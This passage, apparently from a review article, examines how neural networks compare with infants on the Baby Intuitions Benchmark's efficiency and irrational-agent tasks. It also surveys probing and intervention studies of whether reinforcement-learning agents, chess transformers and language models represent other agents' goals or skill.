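This is partly a consequence of the measure. Infants had no clear preference on four of the tasks, and individual infants vary so much that even a real preference produces a small standardised average. A trained network is much more consistent, so the same expectation can produce a much larger value in the network and count as a mismatch. A low gap on this measure is therefore poor evidence that a network reasons like an infant, since a network could also get a low gap if its surprise were the same for every display.

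The training results also weaken Gandhi and colleagues' suggestion that the recurrent networks learned preferences from short clips but could not extract them from longer ones. Stojnić and colleagues report that BC-RNN's error on the training task with two nearby objects was about ten times BC-MLP's, so BC-RNN may never have learned that task well.

### Why the infant and machine tasks can give different answers

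Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks did not expect an agent that had acted inefficiently to start acting efficiently. Gandhi and colleagues had concluded that the recurrent networks expected efficiency even from agents that had shown none. Both papers tested the same network designs, but the infants' inefficient-agent task compares two possible endings to the same history, while the machines' irrational-agent task compares the same ending after two different histories.

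These four imaginary observers show how the results can come apart. The numbers are invented prediction errors.

| Observer | Detour after efficient history | Detour after inefficient history | Efficient path after inefficient history | Irrational-agent task | Inefficient-agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects efficiency from everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Chance | Expects efficiency |
| Has no idea what an inefficient agent will do | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Chance | No expectation |
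| Expects less efficiency from inefficient agents | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Correct | Expects efficiency |
| Expects inefficient agents to stay inefficient | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Correct | Expects a detour |

Gandhi and colleagues interpreted a score near chance as the first of these patterns, but the score alone fits the second equally well, and the later results favour it. After eight clips unlike anything in its training, a recurrent network may predict an inefficient agent's next move badly whichever path the agent takes.

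No infant experiment repeats the irrational-agent task exactly. The closest equivalents are two comparisons, one between Liu and Spelke's first and third experiments and one between Stojnić and colleagues' efficient-agent and inefficient-agent tasks. Neither showed that an agent's history changed infants' response to inefficiency, though the samples were small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, the main support for the benchmark's answer is the 1995 control group, and tests of infants with the benchmark's own clips did not confirm that answer.

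### Do the transformers resemble infants?

Hein and Diepold report that their video transformer's scores match infants' intuitions more closely than those of earlier networks do. Its score of 34.1% on the irrational-agent task might seem to be part of this match, since infants also failed to treat inefficient agents in the way the benchmark counts as correct.

But a score that low means that the network's surprise at a detour was usually higher after an inefficient history, and no infant experiment described here found that pattern. An infant who expected efficiency from everyone would score around 50%. The network resembles infants more closely in its average surprise, which was almost the same after both histories. Even this similarity may have a different cause, because the network receives so little information about the barrier, while infants' success on the efficient-agent task suggests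 that they take barriers into account.

IRENE is an even less certain match for infants. Its 85.7% on the irrational-agent task, though close to the benchmark's target, means that the agent's history changed IRENE's response to a detour. The closest infant comparisons found no such change, so the score doesn't establish IRENE as the most infant-like network on inefficient agents. It also doesn't show whether IRENE expects an inefficient agent to become efficient. Either of the last two observers in the table could have produced the score, and they make opposite predictions on the task that infants took.

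To compare IRENE with infants directly, researchers would need its errors for both endings after an inefficient history. Even then, there would be no clear infant result to match, because the infants' data (p = .119) are compatible with a network that weakly favors the efficient ending and with one that favors neither.

### A successor with interacting agents

In 2024, Li and colleagues extended the benchmark to scenes in which agents affect one another. The transformer they trained for it also scored 80.4% on the original benchmark's irrational-agent task. It works from video, with no scene graph, and unlike Hein and Diepold's earlier video transformer, it keeps the parts of a frame that stay still. This supports the suspicion that the earlier model did badly because it discarded the barrier. The comparison isn't clean, because Li and colleagues also trained their network on twelve additional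 kinds of episode.

The successor has eight tasks with 1,000 episodes each. They keep the original format and form four pairs:

- **Approach:** an agent approaches one of two others, and should later copy the movements of the one it approached. In the instrumental version, the movement could also be an efficient way to reach an object, so copying is less expected.
- **Object goal:** a shape repeatedly ends up at the same object. If it moved by itself, it should follow that object to a new location. If a rotating spinner pushed it, it should end up in the old location, whichever object is there.
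- **Belief:** an agent's goal object moves to another room. The agent should search the new room if it saw the move and the old room if it didn't.
- **Helping and hindering:** an agent should later approach one that removed a barrier for it in preference to a bystander, and a bystander in preference to one that blocked its way.

The transformer was correct in these percentages of pairs, listed from highest to lowest:

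| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| True belief | 97.5 |
| Helping | 60.7 |
| Hindering | 58.3 |
| Object goal: pushed object | 53.5 |
| Approach: instrumental | 50.2 |
| Object goal: self-propelled agent | 40.8 |
| Approach: social | 38.6 |
| False belief | 2.4 |

The network scored 97.5% on true beliefs but only 2.4% on false beliefs because it nearly always predicted that the agent would go to where the object really was, whether or not the agent had seen it move. Li and colleagues point out that the network may not have learned that the grey screens block an agent's view, in which case it would have had no basis for predicting that the agent would act on a mistaken belief.

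The object-goal scores are similar. The network favoured the old location in 59% of pairs with a self-propelled agent and in about 54% with a pushed object. If it had separated agents from objects correctly, it would have favoured the old location less often for the agent.

The helping and hindering scores are above chance and may understate what the network learned. In one hindering episode, the network correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander but drew the agent on the wrong side of the bystander. In training episodes that involve hindering, the main agent always starts near the top of the grid, and Li and colleagues think the network came to rely on this.

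Li and colleagues took the correct answers from earlier infant studies that used other displays, and did not test infants on these clips. The answers for the approach tasks rely partly on unpublished work. The original benchmark also took its answers from infant studies, but the 11-month-olds' responses matched only two of the six. Infants therefore need to be tested on the new clips before a model's low score can count as a difference between machines and infants.

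## What a pass or a fail on the irrational-agent task shows

An observer that estimates how efficient an agent is should pass the irrational-agent task, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program does. But an observer may pass without making such an estimate, and one that fails may still be able to learn to make it.

### A near-perfect pass with no expectation of efficiency

The best evidence against taking a pass at face value comes from a cut-down version of IRENE. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained it on graphs that recorded only local relations (those between entities in neighbouring squares), and trained another version with only remote relations.

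| Test task | Local relations only | Remote relations only | Full IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient action: path control | 31.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Efficient action: time control | 37.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Efficient action: irrational agent | 99.7 | 83.6 | 85.7 |

The paper's appendix gives nearly the same figures for the local version (31.8, 37.2 and 99.4) and somewhat lower ones for the remote version (90.8, 99.3 and 79.2).

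When restricted to local relations, the network scored higher on the irrational-agent task than the Bayesian program's 96.6%. But in about two-thirds of the path-control pairs, its surprise score was higher when an efficient agent took the newly opened short path than when the agent walked around a barrier that was no longer there. If a network doesn't predict that efficient agents will take short paths, it can hardly be detecting that one has stopped being efficient.

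Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to the missing links. Local relations leave many nodes isolated, often including the agent's, so the network gets little information about obstacles that aren't next to the agent or an object. The researchers don't explain why losing this information should raise the irrational-agent score.

One possible reason is that an efficient agent has to walk close to the barrier to get around it. The local graphs then link the agent to the barrier in many frames of the efficient history and in few or no frames of the inefficient one. This separates the histories almost perfectly without reference to the goal or a shorter route. A tiny shift in the right direction in every pair is enough for a score near 100%.

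This result also limits what the experiments on training episodes can show. In those experiments, IRENE did well on irrational agents only when its training had also taught it to expect short paths. That pattern holds for the full network, but the task doesn't generally require an expectation of short paths.

### Passing by copying

An observer could also pass by expecting agents to repeat themselves. Nobody seems to have published this argument, but it follows from the design of the task.

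Stojnić and colleagues say that the violation-of-expectation method protects against low-level heuristics. It usually does, because an observer that expects repetition gets the pair wrong. The irrational-agent task lacks this protection, because only the histories differ:

| Clip | Agent's path | Barrier in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient history | Curved | Yes |
| Inefficient history | Curved | No |
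| Test | Curved | No |

The test clip looks more like the inefficient history than the efficient one, so an observer can pass by predicting that an agent will repeat what it did in similar-looking scenes. After the inefficient history, this observer would predict another curve, and its error would be low. After the efficient history, it would have no barrier-free scene to copy, so it would predict the curve less confidently or predict a straight line, and its error would be higher either way.

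The resemblance may not be perfect. Gandhi and colleagues say only that no barrier blocks the irrational agent's way, so there may be barriers elsewhere in the grid. Stojnić and colleagues report that the number and location of obstacles change between history and test in the infants' version. An observer that compared whole frames might therefore find less to copy than the table suggests.

Copying would explain the scores of BC-MLP, the feed-forward baseline, fairly well. A model that copied would predict that an agent will do what it did in similar scenes, and will otherwise take the short path. In the preference task, only the objects' identities change places, so this rule predicts that the agent will return to its old location, and BC-MLP scored 26.3%. In the multi-agent task, the objects appear all over the grid, so there is no location to copy, and it scored 48.7%. In the path-control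 task, a barrier disappears and the scene no longer matches the earlier ones, so the rule predicts the short path, and it scored 94.0%. On the irrational-agent task, a model following the rule would pass, and BC-MLP scored 73.8%, well above both recurrent models.

Gandhi and colleagues describe that last score as a weak expectation of rationality from an irrational agent. If the copying account is right, BC-MLP predicted another detour. But that account was made to fit the scores after the fact, and other rules might fit them too.

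Repeating old routes explains the results of the local-relations version of IRENE less well. It would account for the low scores on path control and time control. But a network that repeats old routes should also do badly on the preference task, where the unexpected ending retraces the old route, and this version scored 49.8% there. A simple reaction to barriers seems at least as likely an explanation.

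### Is the full IRENE model copying?

The full network's results give more evidence against copying. Like the local version, it scored near 50% on the preference task, so it wasn't simply predicting that agents would return to their old locations. Its irrational-agent score is also much closer to the remote-relations version's score than to the local version's near-perfect one, which suggests that it doesn't depend mainly on whatever cue the local version used. After training on the preference episodes alone, which show agents repeating their choices, it scored 50.7% on irrational agents.

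IRENE's high path-control score rules out a network that always repeats the old route. But the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule that fits BC-MLP's results also passes path control.

The most useful evidence comes from the inefficient-agent task that infants took. After seeing an agent take detours, a model that copies past behaviour should be more surprised by the efficient path. Bortoletto and colleagues report that the older networks were, but that IRENE's responses were in line with those of infants, who if anything looked longer at the inefficient path. If so, IRENE still expected some efficiency from an agent that had shown none, though less than from an efficient agent, as an observer with a graded estimate of efficiency would. However, they present this comparison as a chart of standardised averages, with no test of whether IRENE was reliably less surprised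 by the efficient path.

The full network probably isn't simply copying. It could still be reacting to the mere presence of a barrier, because none of these results distinguishes a barrier that made the detour necessary from one that just happened to be there.

### What a fail says about the network

The background training contains only efficient agents, so a network that learns to predict efficient behavior for every agent is accurate on its training population. If its predictions don't change with an agent's history, the cause may be that population rather than a weakness in its encoder.

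Rabinowitz and colleagues' work with ToMnet supports this reading. ToMnet used an LSTM as its encoder and learned to distinguish two kinds of agents that differed in how strongly they avoided long paths, because its training included both. Recurrent encoders can evidently learn to detect a lasting trait when the agents in training vary in that trait and predictions depend on it.

But the training population can't be the whole explanation. IRENE scored 85.7% with a transformer and 52.4% with an LSTM after training on the same episodes. In an appendix, Gandhi and colleagues also report an offline reinforcement learning model that has a feed-forward context encoder like BC-MLP's and learned from the same videos, with an added reward for being near the goal. It scored 43.2% on the irrational-agent task, 30 points below BC-MLP, although they describe its results as similar to behaviour cloning.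 It also measured surprise by the likelihood of the agent's actions instead of squared error, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

These results make sense if the training doesn't determine how a network responds to a history of needless detours. The encoder, the loss and the mix of episodes may each influence the response. In that case, a fail shows how a particular network happened to generalise, but gives little evidence about what the same design could learn.

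The obvious remedy is to put inefficient agents in the training set. Hein and Diepold recommend more realistic training data that gives models experience with diverse agents. The benchmark's rules allow this, since Gandhi and colleagues say they do not mean to limit models to the background episodes. No one seems to have published scores from a network trained this way.

Training on inefficient agents would have a drawback. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) discusses the same choice in IntPhys, a benchmark that tests whether models notice physically impossible events. IntPhys trains models only on possible events, because a model also trained on impossible ones might learn to recognise them by a statistical feature unrelated to physics. A network trained on inefficient agents could likewise learn the copying rule, in this case that curved walks without barriers lead to more curved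 walks without barriers.

The problem is easier to avoid here than in physics. A consistently inefficient agent isn't surprising, so training can include such agents and still leave out the surprising event, an efficient agent that starts to take detours. Researchers could also train on one kind of inefficiency, such as zigzags, and test on another.

### The size and timing of the surprise

A score doesn't show how large an effect is, so it would help to compare the effect with a gap that is easier to interpret, such as how much the same network's error differs between a detour and a short path. If history changes the error by a hundredth of that gap, then for most purposes the network is treating both agents as efficient.

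Using the average error instead of the highest changes IRENE's and the video transformer's scores by less than five points, too little to reverse any conclusion. But both measures cover the whole trial, not just the detour. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes this problem in networks that predict videos of physical events. Adding up surprise over large regions or long periods makes it hard to tell whether a model reacted to the violation or to some other difference in the scene. The paper therefore marks where and when evidence of the violation is visible, and measures the prediction error only there. On the irrational-agent task, this would mean measuring the error only at the steps where the agent leaves the short path.

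Even then, the error could change for reasons unrelated to efficiency. An unfamiliar history might make all of a network's predictions less certain, and an uncluttered one might make them all more accurate. To allow for this, researchers could show both endings after both histories and calculate:

D = [E(detour, efficient) − E(short path, efficient)] − [E(detour, inefficient) − E(short path, inefficient)]

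Here E is the average prediction error, and the second word or phrase in each pair of brackets gives the history. D measures how much less a detour stands out after an inefficient history. These errors are invented:

| Observer | Detour, efficient history | Short path, efficient history | Detour, inefficient history | Short path, inefficient history | Irrational-agent task | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
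| Less accurate after unfamiliar histories | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.16 | Wrong | 0 |
| More accurate after uncluttered histories | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.06 | Correct | 0 |
| Expects less efficiency after detours | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Correct | 0.15 |

The top two observers get opposite results on the irrational-agent task, although D is 0 for both and neither has changed its view of which path the agent will prefer. With squared error, random variation in a prediction adds the same amount on average whichever path the agent takes, so it cancels out of D. It wouldn't cancel if E were the highest error, because a longer walk gives more chances for a bad prediction. A copier would still have a positive D, so D has to be combined with other controls.

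### What a clean pass would show about intentions

If a network passes and researchers have ruled out all these shortcuts, it responds to how well an agent's path fits the obstacles and the goal. Whether that amounts to representing an intention depends on what an intention is, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about the same question in infants.

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance" towards actions, relating the action, the goal state and the constraints of the situation without attributing mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* states the principle connecting these three elements, which is that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that goal within the constraints. For the jumping circle, the goal state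 is contact with the large circle and the constraint is an obstacle that the small circle can't pass through. These are facts about the scene, so the infant doesn't have to suppose that the circle wants anything or believes the obstacle is there.

Other researchers attribute more to infants. Stojnić and colleagues describe three views. Baillargeon and others argue that infants understand that mental states direct an agent's efficient actions. Spelke thinks infants have a unified set of abstract concepts, including efficiency and what an agent can perceive. Woodward thinks infants' knowledge grows out of their own experience of acting.

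The irrational-agent task can't be used to distinguish between the teleological and mentalistic accounts, for infants or for networks. The agent is assumed to see the whole grid, so its beliefs about the walls are always correct. The two accounts make different predictions only when an agent is mistaken. If a wall vanishes while the agent isn't looking, a detour is wasteful given the real layout but sensible given what the agent believes. An observer that attributed this belief to the agent would find the detour unsurprising, and could fail the task because it understood more about agents than the task allows for. Gandhi and colleagues say that the benchmark covers only intentions and leave perceptions and beliefs to later tests.

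Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, distinguishes having grounds to attribute mental states from actually attributing them. An observer who reads an action as goal-directed has grounds to attribute suitable intentions, desires and beliefs to the agent, but may not do so. Similarly, a network that passed the task cleanly would have the information needed to infer an intention, but the pass would not show that it had inferred one.

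Taken strictly, the teleological principle also differs from the idea of an efficiency parameter. If a goal can explain only a justifiable action, then a needless detour has no goal, and an observer should stop expecting anything in particular from an agent that keeps taking such detours. This is the benchmark's intended answer for irrational agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program still attributes a goal and infers that the agent pursues it badly. Both kinds of observer pass, but they would disagree if the object moved, because only the program would still predict that the agent ends up at the object's new location.

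Infants may use something closer to the program's approach. *Dangerous Ground* reports that infants of 12 to 15 months expect agents to minimise danger, and judge how much an agent values a goal by the danger it accepts to reach it. The paper proposes that infants have a model of how agents weigh reward against effort and danger, and work backwards from an agent's actions to infer these quantities. The benchmark's definition of "efficient" leaves out danger and counts only the length and duration of the path. A curved walk across open floor might be the best route if there were something in the middle worth avoiding.

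People also explain some behaviour without assuming a plan. According to *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, earlier research suggests that people are sensitive to cases in which others follow scripts or habits, which work more like a look-up table than a plan. A shape that takes the same curved path eight times is a good candidate for this kind of explanation. An observer that represented the shape as acting out of habit would pass the irrational-agent task without judging whether the path was efficient.

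Csibra and Gergely, in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, compare three mechanisms by which people might attribute goals: learned associations between actions and their effects, simulation, and teleological reasoning. They argue that inferring a goal from an action, or an action from a goal, requires extra assumptions, and that each mechanism supplies different ones. Copying is closest to association. A pass alone therefore doesn't show which assumptions a network has learned, and those assumptions determine when its predictions will go wrong.

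In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) offers a way to talk about intentions that depends less on the mechanism. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. An observer that lowers its estimate of an agent's efficiency after watching it take several detours is making this kind of revision, although Dennett sets aside the difficult problems that irrationality raises.

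For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds whatever is inside the system. If we judge an observer by the same standard, it takes the intentional stance when its predictions follow that strategy across many varied situations. One task with one kind of detour falls well short of that standard. Even a perfect record might not satisfy someone who thinks a representation has to be a particular state inside the network. Studies of activations try to test for such a state.

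Dennett's examples also show that we can predict efficient movement without concluding that the thing moving has intentions. He describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but can be tricked into taking second-best paths. A network that predicts short paths may have learned a similar regularity about how shapes move. Telling agents apart by their efficiency is more demanding, so the irrational-agent task is worth repairing.

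### Controls that would separate the explanations

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that designers define the ability they want to measure and specify in advance how behaviour should change under controlled manipulations. For the irrational-agent task, the most valuable manipulation would be to change only the barrier's position. Both histories would contain the same barrier and the same curved walk, but in one the barrier would block the direct route, and in the other it would stand just to the side, close enough for the agent to walk past it. An observer could then tell the histories apart only by relating the barrier to the path and the goal.

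Testing on new maps would do the most to rule out copying. If the agent started somewhere else and faced a layout unlike those in either history, the model would have no earlier scene to copy. Varying the shape of the detour would also help, because an agent that plans badly might waste steps in many ways, while one with a habit or a liking for curves should waste them the same way each time.

| Explanation | Result it could produce | What it predicts | Control |
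|---|---|---|---|
| The network estimates efficiency from the path, goal and obstacles | Pass | The effect grows as past detours become more wasteful | Vary the length of past detours |
| It reacts to barriers in the history | Pass | The effect disappears when both histories contain the same barrier | Matched barriers |
| It copies what the agent did in similar scenes | Pass | The effect disappears in unfamiliar layouts | New maps at test |
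| It represents a habit or a liking for curves | Pass | An equally long detour of another shape is still surprising | New shapes of detour |
| It stops attributing a goal to the agent | Pass | It no longer expects the agent to reach the object | Move the object at test |
| Its accuracy changes after some histories, whatever the agent does next | Pass or fail | D is close to 0 | Show both endings after both histories |
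| It learned that all agents are efficient | Fail | The same design passes after training on varied agents | Mixed training population |
| Its encoder loses information about efficiency | Fail | It still fails after mixed training, while another encoder passes | The same mixed training for both encoders |
| It attributes a false belief about the barrier | Fail | The detour is more surprising if the agent saw the barrier go | Remove the barrier in or out of the agent's sight |

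## Evidence from inside the networks

Prediction errors can show that an observer treats two agents differently, but not what it represents about them. Researchers therefore also examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input.

### What each method can show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To probe for efficiency, a researcher would freeze the observer network's weights, show it many efficient and inefficient agents, record its activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new agents, the activations contain information that separates the groups.

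That information may have been just as easy to read from the input. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model will ask its user a question or act. They reached an AUC of about 1.0, meaning they almost always ranked a case where the model asked above one where it acted. But a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and a few facts about its content reached 0.93 to 0.99 on one family of models.

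A probe for rationality on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark could separate the two histories just by detecting the barrier, even if the network did not represent rationality. Researchers therefore compare a probe with the same kind of classifier trained on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. They also shuffle the labels and check that the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

Occlusion means removing part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. It shows which parts of the input matter, but not what the network computes from them. It can also understate the importance of information that appears in several places, because removing one copy leaves the others.

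In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. This is necessary because a network may not use everything that a probe can read. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for an agent's goal and one for its efficiency, and the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe could read the agent's efficiency perfectly, but changing that number would not change any prediction.

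*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the board state from its activations. To test whether the network used this information to predict the next move, researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, sometimes one that no legal game could produce. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board.

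A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The direction in the activations that best predicts a property may not be the one that later layers use, so changing it might have no effect even though the network uses the property. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing an action in a game also alters the history on which later decisions depend. To see the full effect, researchers have to let the game continue.

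### The video transformer's layers

Only Hein and Diepold appear to have published layer activations for an observer on the irrational-agent task. They compared their video transformer's average activations after efficient and inefficient histories. The lowest layers, which attend to the past trials, responded differently to the two. The difference almost disappeared in the higher layers, which Hein and Diepold conclude is why the network treated efficient and inefficient agents alike.

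The difference in the lower layers is weak evidence that the network represented efficiency at any stage. The two histories look different, so almost any network that processes them will have somewhat different activations near its input.

The similarity of the higher layers is more informative, but it doesn't show that they had lost the information about the history. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, of which 990 are identical after both histories and ten differ by 0.5. The average difference is 0.005, yet a probe could use those ten to tell the histories apart every time. Some information about the history must have reached the output, since the history affected the network's predictions. Hein and Diepold report neither a probe at each layer, which would show where the information becomes hard to read, nor an intervention, which would show whether the remaining information affects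 the predictions.

The occlusion test of the past trials used the preference task, where the most influential patch often showed the agent arriving at its chosen object. This is little evidence about efficiency, because the end of a walk doesn't show whether the agent took a direct route. If the network estimated efficiency, occlusion on the irrational-agent task should show more influence from the middle of the walk, where the agent goes around the barrier or makes a detour when there is no barrier.

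Hein and Diepold also removed patches from the test trial of the instrumental-action task. The agent's first and last steps usually contributed most to the error in the network's predicted frame. This supports their view that the network relied on shortcuts from training and had not learned what the key does.

### Where another agent is heading

Other researchers have trained agents to act alongside partners and then probed them for the partners' goals. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) studies three agents that must each cover a different one of three landmarks without colliding. The researchers trained them for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which agents learn together but each chooses its actions from its own observations. Each agent has a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 128 units.

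The researchers then froze the networks, ran 4,000 episodes, and trained linear probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering. Chance accuracy is 33%. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 55% to 80% of the time, and their accuracy rose during each episode. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the raw observations or the agent's actions scored close to chance.

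The network's input suggests that it is doing something simpler than modelling intentions, which is how the paper describes it. An agent receives the other agents' current positions but not their velocities, and it has no memory, so it can't tell which way they are moving. The paper suggests that the probes beat chance at the first time step because the network may assume that each agent goes to the closest landmark. This assumption is much like the nearer-object heuristic of the recurrent observers, and it becomes more accurate as the agents approach their landmarks.

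The comparison with raw observations also doesn't show that training produced this information. Distance is a non-linear function of position, so a linear probe on the observations can't identify the closest landmark. A hidden layer with random weights might also make the closest landmark easier to decode, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't intervene on the activations, so it is unclear whether the agents used the information.

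One change to the training made the probe results easier to interpret. Under ordinary MADDPG, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore probed agents trained with a modified method that shuffled the order of the other agents in the input for each episode. Shuffling weakened the preferences and removed most of the advantage that probes could gain from them. It also raised the agents' success rate from 31% to 40% when they were paired with unfamiliar partners that always went to fixed landmarks.

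### Reading and changing an agent's plan

A more thorough study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), tests both whether a plan can be read from a network and whether the network uses it. The network belongs to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and the plan is that agent's own rather than another agent's. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. Its network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which keep a separate set of 32 numbers for each square of the grid.

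For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to try to make the agent use the long one. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own route, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random probes. For a box's route, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random probes.

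*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), a personal blog post, extends this approach to a partner's goal. Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and have to reach goals at the top through three narrow corridors. Neither is told the other's goal, and they lose reward if they collide. The author trained them together with reinforcement learning, using shared weights and a network similar to the Sokoban agent's.

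The probe's task was to predict which corridor the partner was heading for. Its macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each corridor equal weight, rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by the fifth step. The author takes this as proof that information about the partner's intent can be recovered from the network's memory.

That is true in a weak sense, but the post includes no comparison with a probe on the raw observations. After five steps on such a small grid, the partner may already be in a corridor or in front of one. The probe might therefore be detecting the partner's position, which the network needs anyway to avoid a collision.

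The intervention mostly failed. Adding the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's memory slightly changed the probabilities of its next actions, but not its longer-term behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. The author thinks the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but that the agent's policy doesn't use.

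Other explanations are possible. The agent could see where its partner went next, which might have corrected a false estimate within a step or two. Bush and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by repeating part of their intervention at every step. Alternatively, the agent might not have needed to predict its partner's corridor, if it could avoid collisions just by reacting to its partner's position.

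The author also warns that the probe's result could be an artefact of sharing weights. Shared weights can't reveal a private goal by themselves, and the probe scored at chance at the start, which suggests that they didn't. But they could let the network use what it has learned about its own moves to interpret its partner's, which might not work with a partner trained separately.

The author then tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, using agents that other researchers had already trained. These agents reduce the whole scene to 64 numbers before passing it to their recurrent layer, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM). Adding a probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell which dish the change referred to or who was meant to hold it. This was a failure of the method, so it isn't evidence that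 the Overcooked agents lack a representation of their partners' goals. The recurrent observers on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark would be hard to inspect for the same reason, since no number in their context vectors corresponds to a particular square.

### Opponents in language models

Language models have much larger hidden states, and probes can find information about other players there too. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the pretrained open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The prompt contained the payoffs and a record of past rounds.

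The researchers trained linear probes on the model's middle layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. One probe estimated how often the opponent chose each action. It was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked, but a linear predictor trained on the raw facts in the prompt did almost as well, because the estimate requires little more than counting past actions.

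The more interesting target was the opponent's type. In the hardest version of this task, the possible types differed in their payoffs, so identifying the type meant working out what the opponent wanted. The predictor trained on raw facts stayed near chance on opponent types, so the probe was detecting something the model had computed. This is better evidence of an inferred goal than the landmark and corridor studies. However, Sobotka and colleagues found that the information became less accurate as the inference required more steps.

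Sobotka and colleagues define a model's "internal belief" as whatever a linear probe can recover from its hidden states, so a model can have a belief that it never uses. Steering the hidden states towards a particular belief had little effect on the chosen action, which suggests that these models used their beliefs only weakly. The researchers also calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

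### A chess player's skill

The best evidence that a sequence model can infer another agent's competence, and use it, comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on the written moves of 16 million human games. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both were trained only to predict the next character, and were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

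Strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating the players' skill should help a model predict the next move. To test for such an estimate, Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 further games to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probes used activations between turns 25 and 35. On new games they were 90.5% accurate for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one.

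Probes on untrained versions of the same networks reached 69.3% and 70.2%, so the text of a game contains clues to skill that even random weights preserve. Only the remaining 20 percentage points or so reflect what the models learned. The gap was smaller in an earlier version of the test, partly because most players in the data had similar ratings. In that version, the probe had to predict the exact rating, and its average error was 150 rating points with the trained model and 215 with an untrained one.

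A probe like this could respond to features that only correlate with skill, such as the choice of opening. It may also measure the general level of the game instead of White's own strength, since online players usually face opponents with similar ratings. A good control would be to test the probe on games between players of very different strength and see whether its estimate matches White's.

Karvonen then tested whether the models used the information. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a "skill vector". He added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess engine. Some games started from a board reached by 20 random moves. The table shows the models' win rates, with draws counted as half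 a win.

| Model | Starting board | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | After 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector could have harmed the models' play by disrupting their computation, although at least 98% of their moves were still legal. Disruption is a poor explanation for the gains, especially the large ones after random openings. Karvonen suggests that a model treats 20 random moves as a sign of weak players and continues the game accordingly. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the probe had only two possible outputs and was not trained on such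 games.

The skill vector worked better than a vector taken from the probe, but the difference was small for the larger model. With the probe's vector, the larger model won 42.2% of games after random openings and the smaller model won 24.7%. In the gridworld study, by contrast, the probe's direction had almost no effect. The chess models' activations aren't laid out like a board either, so an intervention can succeed without an interpretable spatial layout.

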